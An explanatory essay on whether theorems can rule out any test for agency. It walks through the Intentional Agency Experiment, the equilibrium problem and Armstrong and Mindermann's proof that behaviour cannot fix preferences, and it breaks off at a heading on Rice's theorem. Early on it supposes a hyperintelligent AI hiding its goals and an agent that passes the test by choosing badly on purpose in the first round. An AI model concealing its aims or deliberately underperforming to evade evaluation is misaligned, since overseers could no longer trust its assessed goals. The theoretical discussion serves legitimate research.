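# Can general no-go theorems rule out every implementation of a theory of agency?

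## The exchange that raised the question, and the terms it needs

A theory of agency is an account of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Philosophers and biologists have argued over such theories since at least the 1940s, and computer scientists have since joined them. Some theories are informal, while others define an agent mathematically, for example as a system that picks whichever action makes its goal most probable. The theories share the loose idea that an agent is a system whose behaviour is directed at a goal, but they differ on what else agency requires.

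Once a theory of agency has been stated, someone still has to apply it by deciding whether a particular ant, thermostat or computer program fits the definition. A no-go theorem is a proof that, given stated assumptions, no method or system of a certain kind can exist. Could such a theorem be general enough to rule out every application of every theory of agency? Or do people recognise agents so easily that any such theorem must rule out less than it seems to?

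The question came up in roughly these terms on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The participants in a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, spent 10 July 2018 writing up ideas they had been thinking about. Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, lists the 28 resulting posts, including "The Intentional Agency Experiment" by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. He offered it as a simple model that others could complicate as needed.

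### The Intentional Agency Experiment

Gietelink Oldenziel first worried about how anyone could discern the intentions of a hyperintelligent AI that has every incentive to hide them. Answering that requires knowing what an intention is. Most people feel that an ant has some agency and a rock has none, but a sceptic can reply that ants seek sugar, rocks seek low ground, and there is no deep difference between them. Gietelink Oldenziel proposed that the difference lies in counterfactuals, which are facts about what would happen if something were different. On this view, having a goal means being disposed to act in a certain pattern across many situations, most of which never occur.

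The test needs a world, an agent R and a goal G. The world is a causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a diagram of variables N0, N1 and so on, joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. The goal is a statement about one of the variables, such as N0 = 10. R has a list of possible actions.

The relevant quantity is P(G | do(a)), the probability that G comes about if someone sets the action to a by intervention. It can differ considerably from P(G | a), the probability of G in the cases where a happens to occur. Suppose ants take a covered path mostly on wet days, and rain dissolves sugar. Then P(sugar | covered path) is low, because the sugar is usually gone when ants take that path. But walking under cover doesn't dissolve sugar, so P(sugar | do(covered path)) may be high. A system whose goal is to get sugar should choose its action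 using P(sugar | do(a)).

The test then runs as follows.

1. The experimenter works out which action gives the highest P(G | do(a)) and asks R to choose.
2. If R chooses anything else, the test ends, and the verdict is that R does not have goal G.
3. If R chooses the best action, the experimenter tells R that this action will fail, so that the probability of G given that action is now zero, and lets R choose again.
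4. The right answer is now the best of the remaining actions. If R picks it, the experimenter announces that this one will fail too, and so on down the list.

The more rounds R passes, the higher its degree of agency. There is no threshold at which a system becomes an agent. Gietelink Oldenziel imagined a continuum with the rock at the bottom, the ant some way up and humans higher still.

In an example of the test with made-up numbers, an ant can try to reach a lump of sugar by walking straight to it (success probability 0.9), going round a stone (0.6), climbing over a twig (0.3) or wandering off (0.05). It walks straight ahead and passes the first round. The experimenter blocks that path with a barrier, and the ant goes round the stone. The experimenter then blocks that path too, and the ant climbs over the twig. An ant that chose at random among the untried options would pass all three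 rounds with probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, so three passes are fair evidence against a random walk. An ant that kept pushing at the first barrier would have passed the first round and failed the second.

Blocked paths also appear in academic theories of goals. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama list three minimal requirements for genuinely purposeful behaviour. One is that the system compensates for disturbances or switches to another strategy. The 2018 test doesn't cover the other two, which concern how an action starts and how it ends, for instance whether the system registers that it has succeeded.

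Gietelink Oldenziel said in the comments that a barrier is only a rough stand-in for step 3. Nobody can tell an ant that a path will fail. The ideal version would let the ant take the path while an omnipotent being kept it from the sugar at the last moment, with everything else in the world unchanged. If a real ant climbs over the barrier and gets the sugar, the experimenter should conclude that the barrier implemented step 3 poorly, not that the ant chose a different action.

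An R that wants G and knows how the test works can hide this by choosing badly in the first round, and step 2 then clears it. Gietelink Oldenziel raised this case himself in the post and conceded that it breaks the model. The test therefore does not cover the system he was worried about at the start, which has a strong incentive to conceal its aims.

### A rock in a bowl

The commenter Vaniver asked how the test tells the ant from the rock. A rock released anywhere in a bowl heads for the bottom. Because the rock overshoots, an observer can rule out some goals, such as reaching the bottom as fast as possible and staying there. But the rock could still have a more complicated goal, and surely an agent can have complicated goals. Vaniver traced the problem to the list of actions. The procedure records what a system does but assumes what it could have done, so it cannot distinguish a rock that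 could either float or roll, and decides to roll, from a rock that can only roll.

Gietelink Oldenziel replied that a rock has no actions to choose among. In his view, it makes sense to talk about actions only when a description of the world leaves out enough detail for alternatives to remain open. In a fully deterministic description, even a human has no actions. Open alternatives are not enough, because a rock balanced on a peak may fall left or right and neither fall is an action. He says a system has actions when someone can present it with a hypothetical situation and learn from its response what it would do.

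This answer deals with the rock but leaves the ant's place on the continuum unclear, since Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that one can put a hypothetical only to a human or a sophisticated robot, not to an ant. Vaniver suggested that the ant at least has sensors, so one can vary what reaches them and see whether its behaviour changes. But the same is true of a thermostat, which does not consider hypotheticals. Vaniver thinks people settle such cases by looking at the machinery, and they see nothing in a rock that could make it float. That is sensible, but it relies on knowledge that the test does not provide.

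Philosophers have discussed the rock problem for decades, using a marble as the example. Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls it the equilibrium problem. A long tradition defines goal-directed systems by plasticity (the system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes) and persistence (it corrects for disturbances). The mechanism that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood near 90% has both properties, with the kidneys removing water and the muscles releasing it. But a marble in a bowl and a pendulum also have both.

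Bedau traces the attempts of the philosopher Ernest Nagel and others to add a condition that the kidneys meet and the marble does not.

- Require at least two independent variables. The marble goes, but a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature gets in.
- Require two independent forces that restore the goal state. The rubber pendulum goes, but a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it gets in.
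- Require the restoring forces to work in coordination. The magnetic pendulum goes, and the kidneys and muscles go with it.
- Require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. Most genuine cases fail, because a working goal-directed system is precisely one that balances the two.
- Require that the balance come from the system's own structure. The marble is back, since smashing the bowl destroys the balance.

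Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition is enough and that the missing ingredient is value. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the list is a good illustration of how this kind of repair tends to fail.

### Worley's guess and the reply

Gordon Seidoh Worley, another commenter, objected to step 2. He doubted that a wrong choice shows that R lacks the goal. He wrote that something has to connect the choice to the goal, possibly some detail about how R operates, and that the test was supposed to discover this connection. Suppose the ant wants the sugar but goes round the stone because it cannot smell that the direct path is open. An experimenter using the test would conclude that the ant does not want sugar. The post had partly addressed this by allowing for near-best choices and for time to think, but the experimenter then has to decide in advance how much error a goal-seeker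 may make.

Worley guessed that the project would run into "something like a NFL theorem" (NFL stands for "no free lunch"), and linked to a result from what he called a slightly different domain. He said he would be happy to be wrong, but he wanted a proof that the test could work. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), his paper dated later that month, gives some reason for this high standard. It argues that people trying to make advanced AI safe would do better to ignore a research programme that would have worked than to pursue one that will unexpectedly fail.

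Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody could supply such a proof, because no one can prove that a mathematical model always applies to the real world. He said Galileo could not have done so either, and that air resistance makes Galileo's results inaccurate in particular cases. He added that step 2 is beyond dispute within the model, since it is part of a definition of intention. He understood the objection to be that there might be "very general No Go Theorems" that apply to any possible implementation of theoretical models of agency. He thought this possible but unlikely, because "in the real world humans are able to discern agency".

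The phrase about very general theorems is therefore Gietelink Oldenziel's summary of Worley, whose own claim was narrower and concerned what would happen to this particular test. The broad question is more interesting, but neither man argued for an answer at any length. One offered a hunch and a link, and the other a single observation about people. Writers on goals in biology have relied on the same observation. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed they knew which things are goal-directed, and he doubts that they were entitled to assume this.

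### The terms

The result Worley linked to is from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Most of the dispute's vocabulary comes from their field, inverse reinforcement learning, which is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do.

A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does in every situation, including situations that never arise. The ant's policy covers what it does when the path is open, when the path is blocked, and even if the sugar were on fire. A *reward function* represents what a system wants as numbers. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, it gives every action in every state a score between −1 and 1. A *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the system's rationality and biases. A *decomposition* of a policy is a planner and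 a reward function that together produce that policy.

One policy can have several decompositions. If an ant always goes round the stone although the direct path is open, it may want sugar and plan badly, or it may want to walk round stones and plan very well.

The link was relevant because each round of the Intentional Agency Experiment reveals what R does in one more situation, which is one more entry in R's policy. An experimenter who completed every round in every possible world would know R's whole policy and nothing else, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a whole policy does not determine the reward function behind it.

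When the evidence fits several hypotheses, people turn to a *prior*, a measure of how plausible each hypothesis is before the evidence comes in. A common prior favours simple hypotheses, and the usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can produce it. An object's complexity also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference is at most a constant that is the same for every object, but that constant can be arbitrarily large for some pairs of languages, and which languages count as reasonable is still an open problem.

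A *no free lunch theorem* is a result that no method does better than another when all possible cases count equally. For example, any rule that predicts the third digit of a three-digit binary string from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings, because each opening pair can be followed by either 0 or 1. Forecasters normally get around this by using a prior. One who expects repetitive strings can do better if those strings are more common. Where even a prior is not enough, one needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as wanting something or acting rationally that observation alone cannot supply. Step 2 of the experiment makes such an assumption, namely that whoever wants G picks the action most likely to bring G about.

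No-go theorems get their name from physics. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online reference work on mathematics and physics, describes them as showing that an approach is impossible even though it may look as if it should work. It adds that they often serve to expose loopholes, because they depend on assumptions. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) divides them into a goal, a set of physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents those assumptions, a framework in which the argument takes place, and sometimes a well-supported background belief. The theorem establishes that these cannot all be kept, but not which of them to give up.

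Dardashti's main case is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967. It ruled out any non-trivial combination of the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries of particles, and it largely ended work on the problem. By 1974 three separate groups had found such combinations, though none of them had been trying to get round the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries with a Lie algebra, and the three groups had used a more general structure without quite realising it.

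Dardashti also warns against being vague about the goal. A proof that no theory of a certain kind can replace quantum mechanics leaves open whether an ordinary computer can reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, even though the two aims sound alike.

### Two senses of "implementation"

The phrase "any possible implementation of theoretical models of agency" is vague in this way. Implementing a theory of agency can mean building a test, a procedure for deciding whether a given system is an agent or what its goals are. Gietelink Oldenziel was attempting this, and it is the main sense here. Implementing a theory can also mean building an agent, a physical system that fits the theory's definition.

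Obstacles to building an agent look different. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally rational agent. Theories of this type place the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than that environment. No machine inside the universe can be larger than the universe, so nobody can build AIXI as defined.

Whether a general test for agency exists has little bearing on whether an ant is after the sugar. If nothing can satisfy a definition of agency, testing for it is trivial, because the correct answer is always "no". Conversely, an engineer might build a genuine agent even if no general test could distinguish it from its imitations.

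### Which systems defeat which tests

The phrase is ambiguous in another way too. Compare two statements:

- Every test fails on some system.
- Some system defeats every test.

The two statements differ only in the order of "every" and "some", but they make very different claims. Every exam may have a pupil who fails it even if no pupil fails every exam.

If every test fails on some system, that system can be different for each test, and it may be one that nobody will ever encounter. Bedau's pendulums fit this pattern. One condition fails on the rubber pendulum. The next rules that pendulum out but fails on the magnetic one. Five failures do not prove that a sixth test would fail, and even if they did, each of the six tests might still classify nearly every system correctly.

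That some system defeats every test sounds more alarming. Taken literally, it is false, provided that each system either is an agent or is not. Consider two worthless tests, one that always returns "agent" and one that always returns "not an agent". For any system you like, one of them is correct. (Worley would later reject the proviso. In a 2021 comment under *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post by the user jbkjr, he denied that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a thing is an agent.)

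A more careful statement limits the evidence to behaviour. Suppose two systems behave identically in every possible situation, yet only one is an agent. Any test based only on behaviour must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them, and more observation will not help. A single such pair would therefore defeat every behavioural test. The argument does not apply to tests that examine the systems' internal workings. It also depends on such a pair existing, which anyone who thinks agency consists in behaviour will deny.

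Gietelink Oldenziel's remark about humans counts against the claim that all tests fail on ordinary cases. If people are usually right about the ants, rocks and other people they meet, no theorem can prove that claim. The remark doesn't count against the claim that every test fails on some system, which can be true even if each test, including human judgement, fails on only one.

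## The case for a barrier: behaviour does not reveal goals by itself

Even an observer who knew everything a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person's wants lead to actions. This is the conclusion of the paper Worley linked to. In an early version, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that any behaviour is compatible with any goals. They then argue, less conclusively, that a preference for simple explanations would pick out the wrong goals.

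### Any reward function fits any policy

The person in the model lives in a world with a finite number of states and actions. They have a reward function R, and their planner p turns it into their policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer has to recover p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer all of π at the start. Watching the person for longer cannot help, because the observer can already predict every action.

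For any reward function, some planner turns it into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

Behaviour does rule out some combinations of goals and ability. If a father loses every game of chess to his daughter, he is not a strong player who is trying to win. But he may be a strong player who wants her to win or a weak player who wants to win himself, and more losses will not show which.

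Practical methods escape the theorem by allowing only a few planners. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues simulated people walking around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars, and tried to infer which food each of them liked. They allowed three types of planner. The first was rational apart from random noise, the second gave in to nearby doughnuts without expecting to, and the third had the same weakness but knew about it. Each type came in two versions, one that knew which restaurants were open and one that did not, making six planners in all. The method recovered the preferences fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann find this unsurprising, since none of the six planners was anti-rational. Even so, some results left open whether the person's choices were very noisy or the person was naive about temptation.

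### A person who waits when hungry

Reward functions compatible with the same behaviour can differ greatly, even in a very small example. A person can be hungry or full, and in either state can eat or wait. This person waits when hungry and eats when full.

Suppose the person has ordinary tastes and a faulty sense of hunger. They like eating when hungry (a score of 1), mildly dislike eating when full (−0.5) and don't mind waiting (0). But they mix up the two states, so in each one they do what would be best in the other. This is the intended decomposition, the one a sensible judge who knew the person would accept. The observer doesn't know it is the right one, and at least four others fit the same behaviour.

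Three of them are degenerate, in that they merely restate the policy. The *indifferent planner* always returns π, so the reward function can be zero everywhere. The *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest reward in the current state. It returns π if the reward function assigns 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other action. The *anti-greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest reward, so it returns π when given the negative of that reward function.

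The remaining decomposition negates both parts of the intended one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every score and then does what p would do. The two sign changes cancel, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

| Decomposition | Hungry, eat | Hungry, wait | Full, eat | Full, wait | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | To eat when hungry and not when full, but they confuse the two |
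| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Greedy planner, reward for following π | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | To wait when hungry and eat when full, and they succeed |
| Anti-greedy planner, that reward negated | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | To eat when hungry and wait when full, but they always do the opposite |
| Intended decomposition negated | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | To avoid food when hungry and eat when full, and they succeed |

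The readings differ on whether a friend should offer this person dinner when they are hungry. The friend should offer it on the intended and anti-greedy readings, but should keep food away from them on the greedy and negated intended readings. On the indifferent reading, it makes no difference. The anti-greedy reading agrees with common sense here only because the person behaves so oddly. For someone who eats when hungry and stops when full, the same construction yields a person who wants to starve but always fails to.

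The intended decomposition and its negation describe two people who behave identically in every situation but want opposite things, so no test based only on behaviour can correctly identify the goals of both.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by *regret*, how far a policy's total score falls short of the best possible total. They imagine a helper who has watched the person and must choose a policy on the person's behalf, perhaps in a world that works differently. A policy's worst-case regret is the highest regret it has under any reward function. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest regret possible for any policy.

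To prove it, take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The helper's policy scores somewhere within that gap. If it scores in the lower half, it falls short of the best policy by at least half the gap. If it scores in the upper half under R, it scores in the lower half under −R, because changing the sign of every score swaps the best and worst policies. The person's observed behaviour is compatible with both R and −R.

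In the example, suppose the helper chooses once in the hungry state and once in the full state. Each choice scores between −1 and 1, so the total lies between −2 and 2, and the highest possible regret is 4. A helper who tosses a coin in each state has a worst-case regret of 2. A helper who follows any fixed rule has a worst-case regret of 4, because some reward function gives −1 to each action the rule prescribes and 1 to each alternative. By this measure, even a lifetime of watching the person doesn't help the helper do better than tossing a coin.

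Worst-case regret is a harsh measure because it counts the strangest reward function as much as the most ordinary one. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound in 2017, for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its reward. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity and asked for more emphasis on it.

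### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate decompositions, though absurd as explanations of behaviour, are among the simplest available. If so, an observer cannot rule them out just by using a prior that favours simple hypotheses.

This is because each one consists of little more than the policy. The indifferent planner can be written as the shortest program that computes π, plus an instruction to ignore the reward function. The reward function that the greedy planner needs can be written as the same program, plus a line that runs it, compares its output with the action taken, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

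The number of bits the extra lines add depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which they add a great many. For this argument, a language is reasonable if some fairly small number of bits C satisfies four conditions.

- Combining a planner and a reward function into one program costs at most C bits more than writing them separately.
- The greedy planner and the zero reward function take at most C bits each.
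- Turning the program for π into the indifferent planner, or into the reward function for following π, costs at most C bits.
- Negating both the planner and the reward function costs at most C bits.

If the policy π has complexity K, the greedy decomposition needs at most C bits for the planner, K + C for the reward function and C to combine them, for a total of K + 3C. The indifferent decomposition also needs at most K + 3C, and the anti-greedy one needs at most K + 4C. No compatible decomposition can be much simpler than these three, because its planner and reward function together produce π and so cannot be much simpler than π. If a human policy took a billion bits and C were 100, each of the three would need at most 400 bits more than the policy.

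Several people suggested other measures of simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains under them. One suggestion was to count running time as well as length. The greedy planner seems slow because it has to run π once for every available action before comparing the actions' scores. But if planners may read the reward function's source code, a slightly longer greedy planner can detect that the code is just a wrapper around π, and run π only once. The indifferent planner takes about as long as π because it ignores the reward function.

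Limiting the complexity of only one component does not work either, because a zero reward function is as simple as possible and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two components to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions. But one could use the indifferent construction in some states and the greedy construction in the rest, and so split the complexity between the two components in any proportion.

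The negated intended decomposition is a separate difficulty because it is not degenerate. It differs from the intended decomposition only by a couple of added minus signs, so a measure that allows the intended decomposition will generally allow its negation too.

### Ambiguities that more observation can cure

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2017 that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous, but the ambiguities they had in mind were milder. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Observing more behaviour can't remove that ambiguity, but a helper can ignore it. Another ambiguity comes from seeing a person in too few environments. If the only café in town serves tea but not coffee, a person's orders there don't show whether they would prefer coffee. Their orders at a second café that serves both could show this.

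Later work has made the problem of too few environments precise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field together with its counterpart in economics. Both usually assume that people maximise their expected reward, apart from random shocks that the observer cannot see. The frequency of each choice then shows how much better one action is than another, including its future consequences. If someone eats 73% of the time and waits 27%, eating is better by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 on a suitable scale. But a person who can be hungry or full, and can eat or wait in either state, has four scores and only one independent frequency per state, which is too little to determine all four.

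The survey describes what is left over. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, let s′ be the state that follows s, and let β be the weight a person gives to the next period compared with this one. Then the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. The symbol E stands for the average over the states that might come next.

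For example, take a person who does not care about anything, so r is always zero. Eating always makes them full and waiting always leaves them hungry. Let β be 0.9, h(full) be 1 and h(hungry) be 0. When the person is hungry, the new reward function assigns 0.9 to eating and 0 to waiting. When they are full, it assigns −0.1 to eating and −1 to waiting. Every plan that starts from hungry has a discounted total of zero, because a penalty for being full in the next period cancels each reward for becoming full. The new reward function therefore gives no more reason to eat than the old one, even though it looks like a strong taste for food.

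As long as the environment stays the same, more data will not distinguish the two reward functions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this as a theorem that holds however rich the data are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to much more general sets of states and actions. But changing the environment can distinguish them. If the food never fills anyone up, the later charge disappears, so someone with the new reward function will eat at every opportunity, while someone with the original one still won't care. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. An observer can also single out one reward function by assuming that one action in each state has a known score, but a wrong assumption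 yields wrong rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly.

Favouring simplicity can reduce this kind of ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that would produce a given policy, then narrows down the candidates by favouring those with a simple structure. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the planner is fixed in advance and the search cannot return a degenerate one.

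These results depend mainly on the assumption that people are rational. Without it, a second environment no longer helps. The person with the faulty sense of hunger also has a policy for unfilling food, and the negated decomposition predicts that policy just as accurately. The methods also don't detect when the assumption is false. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, any policy that gives every action some chance can be interpreted as the rational pursuit of some reward, but that reward need not be the person's own if the person does not behave as the model assumes. Rawat and Rust give the example of setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which always fits perfectly. This is very close to the greedy decomposition, since it rewards people for doing whatever they already do.

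How much an observer can learn depends heavily on the assumed planner, even among fairly sensible ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a film fan trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the fan's average regret shrinks towards zero, copying the fan's last choice is a good way to find the best genre, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that genre is than the others. If the observer instead assumes that the fan picks better genres more often according to a known formula, that formula accounts for the fan's mistakes, so the observer can use them to recover the sizes of the preferences as well, provided the sum of the genres' scores is known.

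In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that a very mild error in the assumed planner, the relationship between preferences and behaviour, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they say they do not expect anyone ever to have a completely accurate account of this relationship in humans. Most work in the field assumes, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate, which a large body of psychological research contradicts. An observer who assumes a nearly correct planner can therefore avoid the theorem but may still infer the wrong goals.

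Knowing a system's goals does not make all of its behaviour predictable either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, that it chooses optimally, and that its beliefs about the treatments are accurate for the patients it has seen. The AI now meets patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%, while under the other the rates are 80% and 40%. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. This observer could find out by watching the AI treat some of the new patients, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has no further behaviour to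 observe.

### Is the intended decomposition really more complex?

The degenerate decompositions are almost as simple as possible, but the intended decomposition could still be simpler. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every additional bit, so if the intended decomposition were 400 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, the prior would favour it by a factor of 2^400. To show that a simplicity prior favours the wrong decomposition, Armstrong and Mindermann have to show that the intended one is longer.

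The argument uses, in effect, a list of mistakes. Each entry is the score of the person's action in a given state minus the highest score available in that state. In the indifferent and greedy decompositions every entry is 0, and in the anti-greedy one every entry is −1. The person with the faulty sense of hunger has entries of −1 when hungry and −0.5 when full. A real human's list would be enormous and irregular because it would cover every bias and lapse.

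Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the list remains complicated even for someone who already knows the policy, so that describing both takes more than K + 5C bits. Anyone who has the intended decomposition can compute both from it with at most C more bits. The decomposition must therefore take more than K + 4C bits, which makes it longer than all three degenerate ones.

The deduction is valid, but its conclusion depends on the assumption. The NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the novelty of Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound called the assumption strong and unjustified, thought the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work, and noted that C could be large, which would make the assumption stronger still. The reviewer later found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, but the final version still presents the claim about human complexity as a conjecture. Armstrong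 and Mindermann did prove that any reward function fits any policy, that worst-case regret is therefore high, and that the degenerate decompositions are nearly as simple as the policy in any reasonable language.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the conjecture by suggesting that the intended decomposition might be the simplest way to generate the policy. People act as they do because of their desires and how they pursue them, so the shortest program for π may contain the intended planner and reward function. If so, the degenerate decompositions would contain them too, plus a few extra instructions, and would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not exclude this. The complexity of human preferences does not refute it either, because the policy is also complex.

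Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. But one could also say that the universe began as an empty void and its only law lists everything that happens afterwards, or that the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. Each of these descriptions is only slightly longer than the shortest way of generating the history. If such alternatives discredit simplicity as a guide to preferences, they should also discredit it as a guide to physics.

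Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, and that this corresponds to finding the policy. Dividing the policy into a planner and a reward function is, he argued, a further step. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions. To work out what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, they change the conditions and keep the laws. If the law simply listed history, the answer would be that nothing would have changed.

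Armstrong's reply is stronger, because π specifies what the person would do even in situations that never arise. An observer with equally complete knowledge of the universe would know how it responds to every change in conditions, and could answer the launch-code question without dividing anything. But an observer could know π and still not know what the person wants.

In discussing the conjecture, Armstrong compared the decompositions to compressed files. One unpacks into the policy alone, while the other also unpacks into a large, intricate list of biases, so it has to be bigger unless the list follows easily from the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what it sets out to prove, since his hypothesis is that the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function, in which case the list does follow easily. Armstrong accepted that this was possible,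 but he saw evidence against it in the failure so far to find a simple way to get from the policy to the biases. That evidence is weak, because nobody has ever had a complete human policy to work from, let alone the shortest program for one.

The negated decomposition is harder for Kokotajlo to deal with. He objected that anyone can negate a theory twice, in physics as elsewhere, and that this doesn't make simplicity useless. In physics the double negation is harmless, because swapping the labels of positive and negative charge leaves every prediction the same. But a helper who gets the sign of someone's preferences wrong will work against that person. Even if the intended decomposition is a few bits shorter than its negation, that difference depends on the language, and a language built around minimising could make the negation shorter.

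Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity is insufficient, though for different reasons. He expected the simplest account of a human brain to have many parts, with no obvious line between a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct.

### Speech and other evidence

People usually learn each other's goals by asking, rather than by inferring them from silent behaviour. One commenter on the dispute argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because a good decomposition should also fit what people say about themselves. For example, someone who says they would be exercising if they were more rational seems to be reporting a bias, and someone who insists that their reward function is not empty seems to be ruling out the indifferent decomposition.

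But speaking is an action, so the policy already includes it, and the indifferent planner returns the whole policy, including the protests. Armstrong replied that an observer has to decide whether a statement is true before using it as evidence about preferences, which requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls themselves an idiot and looks at the floor. Almost anyone would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. They would be assuming that embarrassment is a sign of having failed at something one wanted, a very plausible normative assumption that does not come from the contestant's behaviour.

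The commenter's broader suggestion is more promising. The commenter thought the theorem would apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but that an alien from our own universe would come with a history, and we could use what we know about how such creatures evolve. The theorem does not cover that evidence, because it is not evidence about the alien's behaviour. We would still need a rule that connects evolutionary history to goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. It learns how rewards lead to behaviour from cases in which the rewards are already known, so someone has to know the rewards in those cases first.

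Looking inside the system may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he does. The two reward functions are negatives of each other, and both lead her to call. If Alice ran on a program, its code might show whether she was assessing the cards or assessing Bob. But a human brain has no labelled variables, and even someone reading code would have to be sure that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represented that chance.

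### Which goals a system has

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a planner and a reward function, and ask whether an observer can identify both. They do not ask whether a system has goals at all, and their constructions work equally well for a rock. A rock rolling downhill could be described as greedy (it wants to roll), indifferent (it wants nothing) or anti-greedy (it wants not to roll but cannot stop itself).

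If having no goals means having a reward function of zero, the theorem is a barrier to recognising agents, because every system's behaviour is compatible both with having no goals and with having some. But a theory of agency need not define goals that way. Suppose a theory counts something as an agent if it switches to another route whenever its first route is blocked. Whether an ant does this is a fact about its policy, so the theorem does not prevent an observer who knows the policy from telling whether the ant is an agent under that definition.

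Gietelink Oldenziel's test is less vulnerable than Worley's comment suggests, because step 2 fixes the planner in advance, so the ant's choices can be evidence for or against the goal of getting sugar. But the theorem supports Worley's complaint about that step. If an ant that wants sugar fails a round because it plans badly, no further rounds can rule out that it plans well and wants something else.

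## Whether any algorithm can recognise agents, or be one

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer a complete policy. Real observers never start with one, but an engineer may have a program's code, which determines what the program does in every situation. So if a theory of agency specifies exactly which policies belong to agents, perhaps a second program could read the first one's code and determine whether it is an agent. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute, limits how well any such checker can do. Some biologists and philosophers make a separate and broader claim, that no program could be an agent.

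### Rice's theorem

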